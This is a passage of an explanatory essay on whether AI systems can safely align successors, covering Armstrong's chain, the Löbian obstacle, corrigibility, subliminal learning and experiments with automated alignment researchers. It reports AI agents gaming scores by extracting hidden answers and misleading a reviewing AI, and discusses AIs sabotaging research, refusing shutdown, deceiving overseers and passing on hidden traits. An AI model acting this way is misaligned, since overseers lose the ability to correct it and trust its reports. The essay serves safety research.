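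Commenters on Salib's argument suggested that an AI could improve itself at little risk by running on faster processors, building up better knowledge of the world, training narrow AI tools, or making copies of itself that it deleted after each task. Salib replies that these improvements are less likely to transform what an AI can do. But Turchin's *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (2018) argues that small gains in hardware, learning and code could together produce a mild form of superintelligence, even without recursive self-improvement. Another commenter suggested that an AI could change itself gradually and restore a backup if its goals began to drift. But a version with different goals would want to keep them, as Salib points out, and might not allow the restoration.

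The makers may also order the improvement anyway. Salib acknowledges that people could waste the advantage of a cautious AI by pushing its abilities past human level against its wishes. An AI that mainly wanted to follow instructions might not object. One that did object could refuse openly or sabotage the work by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. Salib suggests that such sabotage might save people from themselves. They would also have an AI secretly interfering with their research, and they could not count on it to stop there.

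Using an AI as an alignment researcher raises a further difficulty. On Salib's account, a misaligned AI holds back from building a successor because it can't align one to itself. Alignment research is meant to remove that obstacle. The AI's caution would therefore protect people only until its research succeeded, when it could use the result to build a successor loyal to it rather than to people.

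### Hall's doubt about where self-improvement starts

The claim that the seed can be about human-level assumes that human-level ability is enough to start self-improvement. Yampolskiy reports a contrary argument, credited to the AI researcher John Storrs Hall, that starting the process requires "hyperhuman" ability. Yampolskiy calls this "a kind of 'Catch 22'", because self-improvement was supposed to produce that ability. Yampolskiy thinks the true minimum is unknown and may be about human level, but notes as a reason for doubt that people carry the code for their own intelligence in their DNA and still don't understand how it produces a mind.

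Hall's earlier paper, *Self-improving AI* (2007), makes a milder claim. Hall asks whether there is a level of ability above which a mind can improve itself without limit. Chimpanzees are clearly below it, since they will never create even a chimp-level AI. Hall suspects the average person may be just below it. The scientific community as a whole seems to be above it, because when one scientist gets stuck in a mistaken view, others can find a way around it. A fast AI of average human intelligence might therefore do a great deal of work without ever reaching unlimited self-improvement. Hall concludes that such improvement needs a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and will be slower to start than many people expect.

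This is only a small correction to the idea of a human-level seed if "human-level" already means as good as the best researchers. Requiring a community is more demanding, but people could run many copies of one model, so a community might exist soon after its first member does. However, the copies would share blind spots and might be worse than human scientists at correcting one another.

The stronger claim that Yampolskiy reports looks doubtful now. Researchers of human ability built every existing AI, and each generation has been better than the last, so enough AI systems with the same skills and similar computers ought to be able to continue the work. Hall also expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but programming turned out to be one of the first skilled jobs that AI did well. Conitzer points out that AI already speeds up the creation of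 new models while people do the remaining steps, and that a few important improvements to training methods might let an AI train a model more powerful than itself.

The doubt still applies to full automation to some extent. As Conitzer says, it is unclear how far present abilities show that an AI could design and create a significantly better successor on its own. Judging which research to pursue might require more ability than present systems have, or more than people have.

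Suppose self-improvement without human help did need an ability of 130 on the invented scale. Under A(c) = 0.9c, making that seed safe would take a maker of 117. People at 100 could not do it alone, but they could build a safe system of 111, use its help to build a safe system of 123, and then use that system to make the seed safe. Under A(c) = c²/125, the series would stall before anyone could make the seed safe. If Hall's doubt is right, people would run the process for longer, but the seed would be harder to make safe.

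### AI built by others

A safe seed AI makes only its own successors safe, not other AIs. People might still build a dangerous superintelligence directly, without self-improvement, and Salib notes that weaker systems could also do serious harm by hacking or helping someone make biological weapons.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue that if one team builds a human-level AI and handles it carefully, other teams are probably not far behind and may be less careful, especially if governments see the technology as a race between nations. At the October 2026 event that Conitzer attended, some people described the situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Everyone would be better off if nobody started recursive self-improvement, but each company or country would rather start it than leave it to somebody else. Others thought the comparison was inaccurate.

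The restraint that keeps a careful series safe is a disadvantage in such a race. With the two invented thresholds, a developer that built only what it could make safe would improve its systems by 11% per generation, while one that built whatever it could would improve them by 25%. If both started with an ability of 100 and took the same time over each generation, their tenth successors would reach 287 and 931. A friendly AI that stopped because it could not make its next successor safe would fall behind even faster.

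The careful developer might start far enough ahead that this would not matter, or governments might hold other developers back. The friendly AI could also help defend people against other systems, or share its safety methods with the developers building them. But it would then have to deal with machines it had not designed, whose makers might not want its help.

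## Whether friendliness survives from one generation to the next

A friendly seed AI leads to a safe superintelligence only if every system between them passes its friendliness on. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, designed a procedure for this in an unpublished manuscript from 2007. In *Chaining God* (2008), a summary for a mailing list, Armstrong admits that the idea of limited humans guiding a supremely intelligent AI "seems ridiculous". He proposes putting a chain of other AI systems between the humans and that AI, each somewhat less capable than the one above it.

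### Armstrong's chain

Alex_Altair, in *AGI Chaining*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, gives more detail. Together the two accounts describe four steps:

1. People build an AI that is only a little more capable than they are, and satisfy themselves that they can trust it.
2. That AI checks whether a more capable successor is trustworthy. It then stays at its own level, so that it can still talk both to people and to the successor.
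3. The successor does the same for the next AI, and so on up the chain.
4. The most capable AI works out what would follow from adopting particular moral systems, and people decide whether they would accept the results.

The last step relies on Armstrong's view that people are clueless about predicting the consequences of certain decisions but good at judging whether those consequences are acceptable. The aim is a very good outcome that doesn't kill anyone, not necessarily the best possible one, and the result will depend on choices people make along the way. In a seminar abstract, Armstrong describes the benefit as reducing the hard problem of friendliness to "the somewhat easier problem of trust".

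Trust is probably easier at the bottom of the chain, where people have to judge a single AI close to their own level. But the chain works only if every system in it is reliable. In a chain of 22 AI systems, anything the top one tells people has to pass through the other 21, and any system that misunderstands or lies can mislead everyone below it.

Armstrong accepts that the method is slow and conservative. Each AI can improve on its maker only as far as the maker can still understand it, and the checks at every level take time. Starting again means going back to a seed that people can understand. Armstrong also doubts that the chain would produce anything near the best possible future, because it learns only from present human values.

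The wiki entry lists several ways the chain could fail. If an AI at any level seems untrustworthy, or passes its checks and then behaves badly, people should collect what information they can and start from scratch. If the chain keeps failing, or the AIs report that it is holding back further progress, people can accept that limit or risk using an AI they don't trust. They will at least have done some safe research by then. If the AIs refuse to shut down and can prevent people from forcing them to, people can only try to negotiate. If the chain breaks without anyone noticing, people are probably doomed. These remedies all require someone to notice the failure, so the quality of the checks matters more than the number of AIs in the chain.

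### Why an AI can't simply prove its successor safe

The most reliable check would be a mathematical proof that the successor is safe. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building other agents very similar to themselves, with similar goals. They called these "tiling" agents because the pattern repeats, as on a tiled floor. The most straightforward version runs into a problem they named the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

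Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant and takes an action only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that it won't hurt anyone. The AI is considering handing the plant to a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. It can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, because an AI that could predict them all would have little need for a successor. It therefore needs to prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. Because both use the same axioms, this amounts to proving that its own proofs are reliable.

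Löb's theorem prevents a proof system from proving its own reliability about any statement it cannot already prove, as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains. If the system can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true", it can also prove X itself.

To see why, let X be the statement "opening valve 7 will hurt nobody". Assume that the system can prove that X is true if X is provable. Logicians have a standard method for constructing a sentence that refers to itself, and it yields a sentence L that says "if L is provable, then X is true". The argument then goes as follows:

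1. Suppose L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable, and the two together give X. So if L is provable, X is provable.
2. By assumption, X is true if it is provable. So if L is provable, X is true.
3. Step 2 is exactly what L says, so the system has proved L.
4. L is therefore provable, and by step 2, X is true. The system has proved X.

If an AI could prove all its own proofs reliable, it could use the same argument to prove any action safe, even a disastrous one, without examining what the action would do, so its proofs would be worthless.

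The AI can get round this by giving its successor weaker axioms. One proof system can establish that another is reliable if, for example, it has an extra axiom to that effect. But the successor lacks that axiom, so it must give its own successor still weaker axioms. An AI that started with 22 such axioms, each added on top of the last, could begin a series of at most 22 handovers. Each system might think faster than its maker, but it could prove fewer actions safe, a serious handicap for a system with more power to do harm.

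### Attempts to get round the obstacle

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two partial solutions found by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Each produces an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next. The agents' power to prove things never falls below a level set at the start, just as the numbers 1.1, 1.01, 1.001 and so on keep falling but never drop below 1. An endless series of provably safe handovers is therefore possible despite the obstacle, but it requires rather contrived proof systems.

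The same 2013 paper proposes the simpler precaution of letting the second agent think but not act. An AI improving itself could follow this rule by rewriting the code that comes up with plans but not the code that approves them. The approving code would then never get any better, and might eventually have to judge plans that it is too limited to assess.

Another suggestion is that the agent should believe, without proof, that its logic is sound. *escaping the loebian obstacle*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the agent could then accept proofs from any source that used the same logic, including a subordinate with more computing power. A commenter objects that the agent now has a new logic, the old one plus the extra belief, which still doesn't prove its own soundness. The agent could trust a successor that used the old logic, but that successor would again be weaker than its maker.

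The obstacle also affects several standard logics of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these logics become inconsistent when they describe agents that can reason about themselves, and presents two new logics that avoid the problem.

A more promising approach may be to stop requiring certainty. *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which Christiano co-wrote, discusses a method of estimating quantities from arguments that fall short of proof. If such an estimator learned that a good argument existed for a number being large, it could raise its estimate without seeing the argument, then lower it if a problem emerged. Because its conclusions are always open to revision, Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent it from trusting itself in this way.

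Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, develop this idea for agents that weigh probabilities and choose whatever they expect to turn out best. They credit Armstrong with noticing, in 2013, that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to such agents. They define one agent as trusting another if, given the chance to modify the other, it wouldn't prefer to do so. Their first theorem shows that an agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself if it chooses its whole plan of action at once and its rewards depend only on its behaviour, not on how it thinks. This is because, for every plan that includes rewriting itself, another plan produces the same behaviour without any rewriting.

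Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this result, because an agent that decides everything in advance never has to trust a later decision. A more realistic agent makes one choice at a time, but it may fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks its other choice is probably red, it will press red too. The second theorem assumes that the agent never falls into such traps, which Demski and colleagues themselves call "bold and unjustifiable".

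Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. According to *understanding trust project update*, a follow-up paper called *Communication & Trust* allows that any action might disrupt the agent's computation, whereas the earlier paper treated self-modification as a separate kind of action that always worked. A 2026 note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, replaces an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs with one that learns, and shows that, under further conditions, the learning agent's average error shrinks towards zero. Demski and colleagues still say that such theorems have "a long way to go" before they can give significant practical advice.

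*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) treats self-improvement as a loop in which a change goes ahead only if it passes a check. No checking procedure can guarantee both reliability and progress in every case if the systems can be of any size. Designers can recover the guarantees when size is limited, which is encouraging because real computers are finite.

Even a perfect tiling theorem would show only that an agent keeps the properties it has. A paperclip AI could satisfy the theorem as easily as a friendly one, and a seed with a slight error in its goals would preserve the error. Present-day systems are also very different from the agents in the theorems. They are neural networks with billions of parameters, and nobody knows how to prove that one will behave well. For now, an AI that checks its successor has to rely on tests and other evidence, and some of its judgements will be wrong.

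### How small risks add up

Suppose it takes 22 handovers to reach superintelligence, as in the invented series where a maker needs nine-tenths of the ability of the system it makes safe. Suppose also that the handovers are independent and that one failure ruins everything after it. If each handover succeeds with probability p, the whole series succeeds with probability p²², which is about 80% when p is 99% and about 32% when p is 95%. For the series to have a 95% chance of success, p has to be about 99.8%.

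People could not confirm a figure that high from experience. Even if all handovers were alike, they would need to see nearly 1,300 successes in a row to be 95% confident that handovers were that reliable, and a series of 22 would end long before then.

The calculation also weakens the case for small steps. Splitting each step in two gives 44 handovers. If each still succeeds 99% of the time, the overall chance of success falls from 80% to 64%, and if each carries half the risk, it stays at 80%. Smaller steps help only if the risk falls faster than the size of the step, which is less likely because any retraining carries some risk, however small the step.

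The 22 handovers are probably not independent, though, because successive systems would probably share training methods, tests and blind spots. Separate pieces of evidence for their safety could therefore all be wrong together. In the extreme case, every outcome depends on whether the shared method has a single flaw, so if each handover has a 99% chance of success, the whole series does too. That is better than the 80% chance with independent handovers, but if the flaw exists, every system has it and none is likely to notice.

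The risk could also grow from one handover to the next. Suppose the chance of failure is 0.1% at the first handover and rises by a fifth each time, because each system is harder to assess than the last. By the 22nd handover the chance of failure is about 4.6%, and the chance that all 22 succeed is about 76%. People would get little warning, since there would be about a 97% chance that the first ten all succeed. The risk could equally well shrink, if makers became better at checking faster than their successors became harder to check.

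### Whether a correctable AI repairs its successors

All these figures treat a failure as permanent. Christiano has argued for a more hopeful view, most directly in his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down, and helps them do so. He claims that a sufficiently corrigible AI will tend to become more corrigible and will want its successors to be corrigible too. On this view, its makers only have to land somewhere in a broad region, from which later systems will move towards the centre. Redwood Research describes a similar idea, the "Basin of Good Deference".

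Suppose an AI wrongly believes that people want short safety reports with the doubts left out. If its goal is to produce such reports, it will build a successor with the same goal, because by its own standards nothing is wrong. But if its goal is to do what people want, it has reason to ask them what that is and tell them where it is unsure. It also has reason to build a successor that will listen too, so the mistake lasts only until somebody points it out.

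Later systems are much more likely to be sound if flawed systems can produce sound successors. Suppose a sound system has a 1% chance of producing a flawed successor at each handover. If flaws are permanent, the 22nd system is sound about 80% of the time. If a flawed system has a 90% chance of producing a sound successor, this rises to about 99%. Even a 10% chance raises it to about 92%.

Yudkowsky doubts that the region is broad or stable. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that capable reasoning tends to work against corrigibility, since almost any goal gives an AI a reason to prevent people from changing it. He compares making an AI corrigible to getting a system that has learned arithmetic to say, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception conflicts with the rest of the arithmetic the system knows, and a more capable successor would presumably be better at noticing the conflict.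 Christiano's supporters can reply that corrigibility isn't an exception for an AI whose main goal is to help people, because people who want help usually also want to be able to correct the helper. Which of them is right depends on whether training can produce an AI with that goal, rather than one that has other goals and tolerates correction for now.

A second difficulty is that some flaws affect the wish for correction itself. For example, an AI might learn to keep its overseers satisfied by controlling what they see. It would pass its tests, and its successor might be even better at this. The 90% repair rate could be realistic for ordinary mistakes, but the rate for flaws like this one, which are also the most dangerous, could be close to zero.

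Repair also requires someone to point out the mistake. People can do this as long as they understand what the AI is doing, and a corrigible AI would try to keep them informed. In later generations, other AI systems would have to point out mistakes, and they might have the same flaw.

Nobody has worked out mathematically how an AI could pass corrigibility on. Soares and colleagues, in a 2015 paper also called *Corrigibility*, looked for goals that would make an agent accept a shutdown button, without blocking it or trying to get people to press it, and build the same behaviour into any system it created. None of the proposals they examined met all the requirements. This doesn't refute Christiano's claim, which relies on an AI's general wish to be helpful and not on a special rule about a button. But the claim still has no proof, and nobody has measured how large a flaw a corrigible AI could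 repair.

### Traits that pass between models

Experiments on real models show that one model can pass its traits to another without people noticing. Developers often train new models partly on the output of older ones, and they can read that output and remove anything objectionable. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that a trait can still pass through such a filter, an effect called subliminal learning.

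Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They tell one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format. Then they train a second copy, the student, on the remaining sequences, without telling it anything about cats. When asked to name its favourite animal, the student often chooses cats, in one case answering "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that students of an owl-loving teacher also mention owls when they answer everyday questions.

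Nief and colleagues trained students on 10,000 such sequences and then collected 5,000 answers from each. When Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was trained by a teacher whose favourite was wolves, the share of its answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. In that test, the model's usual opening line, which identifies it as Qwen, came before both the training examples and the test questions. The share reached 97.9% when the opening line identified the model as ChatGPT instead. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites two studies in which a harmful trait, misalignment, also passed from teacher to student to a statistically significant degree.

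*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a geometrical explanation. A model's parameters define a point in a space with very many dimensions. Making the teacher love cats moves it a distance ε from the original model, in some direction d. Training on the teacher's numbers moves the student a small step δ from the same starting point. The squared distance between student and teacher then changes by |δ|² − 2ε(δ·d), where δ·d measures how far the student has moved in the teacher's direction. If the student moves even slightly in that direction, and the update is small enough, the second term outweighs the first and the student gets closer to the teacher. The student has picked up some of whatever made the teacher love cats, although the numbers have nothing to do with cats.

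The explanation assumes that teacher and student start from the same point, and Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the two came from different base models. So a successor made by adjusting a copy of its predecessor is probably more exposed to the effect than one trained from scratch. Either kind of successor could still pick up bad habits from text in which those habits are visible.

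Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They got it with LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving the original model's weights fixed and training a small add-on. The effect was strongest when the add-on was of medium size, and it vanished when they trained the whole model. Cat preferences passed best with a fairly small add-on and eagle preferences with a larger one, while dolphin preferences didn't pass at all. The student also had to see similar instructions in training and in the test. When the training instructions opened with a line telling the student it was Qwen and the test instructions left that line out, the figure for wolves fell from about 50% to about 13%.

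Other researchers disagree about how much the size of the add-on matters. *Subliminal Steering* cites Feng (2026), who found the effect at every size after adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data for each. That makes it hard to dismiss subliminal learning as a quirk of one setting, but it is consistent with Nief and colleagues' finding that the effect vanished when they trained the whole model. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains them.

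Leaving out part of the training data may prevent the effect. Nief and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schrodi and others traced it to the points in the number sequences where student and teacher would have chosen different continuations. When the researchers left those points out of the training, the effect disappeared. The method requires somebody to suspect a trait and have a clean model for comparison, which would be harder if every available model had the same fault.

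These experiments cover a single handover, from one teacher to one student. The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* cites a study in which measures of alignment shifted over a limited sequence of updates, and treats longer sequences as an open question. The survey also points out that an AI might relax its criteria for accepting successors if it revises how it improves itself. Any guarantees about the old method would then need to be checked again.

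In June 2026, Anthropic described the same danger as one possible future. The rare misalignment in today's models could compound as the models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control. Alternatively, the models could be aligned and capable enough to find solutions people have missed, or wise enough to stop if they found none. Anthropic gives no probabilities, and says people may be unable to build the tools needed to tell which was happening.

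## Whether human-level ability is enough to do the research

A series of AIs in which each helps align the next can't begin until some AI can do useful alignment research. Jan Leike, who then worked at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that this AI wouldn't have to be smarter than its makers. Because people can solve only a small share of all possible problems, and a permanent solution to alignment may not be among them, Leike proposed a smaller goal. He called it a "minimal viable product" for alignment, meaning a system aligned well enough to speed up research into aligning more capable systems.

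Such a system would rely on speed and numbers rather than greater insight. Leike also thought people would find it easier to recognise a promising idea than to come up with one, so they could ask a model for a hundred ideas, or a million, and keep the best. The system could work without access to the open internet. Its makers wouldn't need to get all its knowledge out of it, as long as they sometimes got something useful.

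Some critics doubt that people could judge an AI's alignment proposals. Leike replied that people who can't recognise a good proposal, even with an AI's help, won't know which human proposals to adopt either. That is a fair point, but AIs doing the research would make proposals harder to judge, because they would produce far more of them and might write some to mislead.

OpenAI adopted the idea in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, that had four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. OpenAI gave the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods could detect them. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team, so nobody found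 out whether the plan would have worked.

Leike restated the case while at Anthropic, in his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*. He argues that if people can work out how to align a superintelligence, then an AI as good as people at alignment research can too. His conclusion is no more certain than the premise that people can work this out.

A human-level AI might be able to start the research even if people can't work out how to align a superintelligence themselves. In the 2023 podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Daniel Filan asked what the automated researcher would work on. Leike expected it to look first for better ways to align the next version of itself, rather than a superintelligence. That next version could then take on harder problems.

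### How far speed and numbers can go

Leike also told Filan that automated researchers might do thousands of years' worth of work every week. McAleese used Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to work out what even one thousand years a week would require. If AI does a fraction p of a job instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole job gets faster by a factor of 1/(1 − p). Automating half the work doubles the speed, and automating 90% makes the job ten times as fast.

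A thousand years is about 52,000 weeks, so doing a thousand years of work in one week takes a 52,000-fold speed-up. If automating a share p of tasks makes research 1/(1 − p) times as fast, that speed-up requires automating about 99.998% of tasks. Leike's target in the interview was to automate 99% or 99.9% of tasks, which would make research 100 or 1,000 times as fast. Even a 1,000-fold speed-up would yield only about 19 years of work a week.

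Human review alone would keep the speed-up well below 52,000-fold. McAleese imagines a paper that takes a person 100 hours to produce and one hour to read and evaluate. If AI produced such papers instantly but a person still read each one, output could rise at most 100-fold, to about two years of research a week. At 52,000-fold, the reader would have about seven seconds for each paper, or could read one paper in 520 properly and accept the rest unread.

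More readers would help. A thousand years of research a week is the output of 52,000 people, so if each reader can cover the output of 100 people, 520 readers could keep up. But only about six hundred people work in technical AI safety, and most of them would have to stop doing research to read instead.

Estimates of the gains so far are much smaller. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Under Amdahl's law, a fourfold gain corresponds to automating 75% of the work. Leike mentions an informal poll from a few months earlier, in which alignment managers were willing to give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. A manager who would give up a quarter of the team, but no more, thinks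 the tools make each remaining person about a third more productive. The two polls asked different questions about different models, but neither suggests a gain close to 100-fold. Anthropic has also run into the limit that the law predicts, because people there can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents did alignment research with very little human direction. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem called weak-to-strong supervision: how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher represents people trying to train an AI smarter than they are.

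In the main version, the teacher was a small model that predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and it was often wrong. The student, a model about eight times as large, then learned from those predictions. A student that simply imitates its teacher will learn the mistakes too, but one that learns the intended task can do better than its teacher.

Wen and colleagues measured success by how much of the gap between teacher and student a method closed:

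performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the student gets after training on correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time. A student that learns from the teacher and is right 70% of the time has recovered half the gap.

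Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days. In the invented example, these results would be accuracies of 64.6% for the humans and 79.4% for the agents. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, many more than the two people could have, and cost about $18,000. The human work may have cost about as much. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid human researchers in a later study, two people working eight-hour days for seven days would earn nearly $17,000.

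Each agent had its own workspace, chose its own ideas and ran its own experiments. The agents posted their findings on a shared forum and sent their predictions to a server, which returned a score. Some of the successful ideas came from directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. One agent, for example, looked at how the student already grouped similar examples before any training. It kept the half of the teacher's marks that fitted those groups best and trained the student only on those, which recovered 0.75 of the gap.

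People had chosen the problem and the measure of success, and had given each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that their result was still almost three times the human one. More detailed guidance hurt performance. Agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents that could first test an idea with a small experiment.

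The figure of 0.97 probably overstates how well the agents did, since they could submit as many predictions as they liked and adjust their methods to the test. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on kinds of task they had not been developed for. The better one recovered 0.94 of the gap on judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 on judging computer code, which was still double the human result. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at judging code.

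Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method had recovered 0.78 of the gap between the small models, but it improved Sonnet 4's score by only half a point, which could have been chance. They tested only one method, and they suspect that their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude. But they also found that the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were working with, and a method that does this is likely to fail on others.

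Some agents cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and told the student to choose it without consulting the teacher. In the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Agents also found a way to extract the hidden answers from the server by changing their prediction for one question and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this, and when they blocked one trick, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

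This kind of cheating is very different from scheming, since the agents were trying to get a higher score and may not have had any hidden objective. But it still complicates Leike's plan, because the agents were researching how people might supervise AI systems smarter than people, and they could do that research well before anyone could trust them to do it honestly.

### Ten faults and 28 human researchers

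A single problem with a single score is a narrow test of research ability. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten faults to correct, including agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, lying, seeking power, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small open model with two to seven billion parameters.

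An agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on a single processor, received its scores on three to five tests, and started again with what it had learned. This went on for up to 48 hours. Each test measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed, and the overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. With two tests, closing 40% of the gap on one and 10% on the other would score 20%. If a method brought no improvement on one of the tests, its overall score was zero, so an agent gained nothing by improving only the easy ones.

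For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further trials still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In most cases they also reduced the fault in open-ended conversations, where another AI invented new situations to provoke it. These results are more encouraging than the failed transfer to Sonnet 4, although the larger models were still far smaller than leading ones.

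The corrections may have harmed the models' other abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 points. The models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, and for five of the faults the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. With so few test questions, each drop could be chance, but it is suspicious that all ten scores fell.

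For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents needed an average of 6.4 hours of searching to surpass it.

The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could see their scores and try again, while the human researchers could not revise their ideas after submitting them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably contributed to it. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities, but this may be due more to the lack of a second try than to the researchers' skill.

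Another comparison in the same study avoids most of these problems. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea and 30 from ideas the agents chose themselves, and the two groups did about equally well. On faults that researchers can measure quickly, a good first idea seems to matter less than the chance to test and revise it. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

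Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, and none of the 39 was a method they reported. In 26 cases, an agent had rerun the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, it had copied the format of the tests into its training data while trying to avoid notice, and in eight, it had tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposals. Some cases involved more than one of these. The true rate could be higher, because the AI that confirmed the cheating was the same model as the agents and might have missed cheating that they treated as acceptable.

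Most of this research used a strong AI to correct weaker ones, but bootstrapping needs an AI that can help align one stronger than itself. Chen and colleagues also made an early attempt at this, asking Claude Sonnet 5 to correct all ten faults in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The Opus model was slightly more capable, scoring 158 on an index of general ability compared with Sonnet 5's 156. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples in about 60 hours. The best set brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of its conduct, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

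This is some evidence that A(c) can be lower than c, at least for a small step and for faults that people already know how to measure. It isn't strong evidence, because Anthropic had already given the unfinished model some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was choosing examples to raise that model's score on the same audit. A model's audit score can improve more than its behavior in use.

### Choosing what to do next

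In both experiments, people decided what was worth studying. Researchers call the ability to make such choices "research taste", and Anthropic has tried to measure a small part of it. The company looked at sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher took an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the person's choice.

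Anthropic chose moments when a person had made a poor decision, and Claude Mythos Preview did better than the person 64% of the time, up from 51% for the company's best model five months earlier. At another 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

Whether a model's choices would be better overall depends on how often people choose poorly. If the two rates applied to all decisions, the model would choose better than the person more than half the time only if the person chose poorly in more than about two-thirds of them. Experienced researchers presumably do better than that. The models could still be useful for second opinions if someone could tell which of their objections to take seriously.

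Leike thinks AI's weak research taste need not slow the work much, because alignment researchers spend very little of their time on decisions that require taste. If those decisions took 5% of their time, and AI did everything else instantly, research could go up to 20 times as fast with people still making all of them. Any further speedup would require AI to make some of those decisions too. Leike suggests training models on examples of good taste, or letting them try many things and keeping whatever works. The models could also repeat the most interesting results several times to check them.

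Trying everything is practical when each trial takes little time and computing. In the August study a trial took half an hour, so 150 of them needed about 75 hours of computing. If each trial took a month on a large cluster and couldn't start until the previous one finished, 150 would take more than twelve years. Some faults may appear only in large models after days of independent work. For studying those, a researcher who can guess which few experiments to run is much more valuable than one who runs them all.

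### Whether more researchers would find a missing idea

One argument against relying on human-level researchers is that alignment may need an idea nobody at that level will have. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an honest human-level AI would tell its makers that it couldn't solve the problem either. They think the work needs an AI smarter than humanity's geniuses. On this view, extra copies do not help. A thousand good engineers from 1850 would have improved the steam engine quickly, but it is much less clear that they would have thought of the nuclear reactor.

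The experiments give this worry some support. In the August study, 98% of the methods that agents tried for reducing agreement with mistaken users followed one approach from an earlier paper. In a single comparison, Chen and colleagues took away the survey of earlier research, and the agents' score on this problem fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. The agents seem to have been good at applying and combining published work.

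The human researchers were no more original, however. An AI judge rated the novelty of methods for two of the faults, giving the agents' winning methods 39 and 42 and the human ideas 36 and 41. Chen and colleagues then told the agents that only novel methods would be accepted, and the winners' ratings rose to 64 and 66. One of the more novel methods did much better in the open-ended conversations, and the other did worse. AI systems have since proved famous mathematical conjectures, so they can sometimes supply ideas that people have lacked, at least where a computer can check the result.

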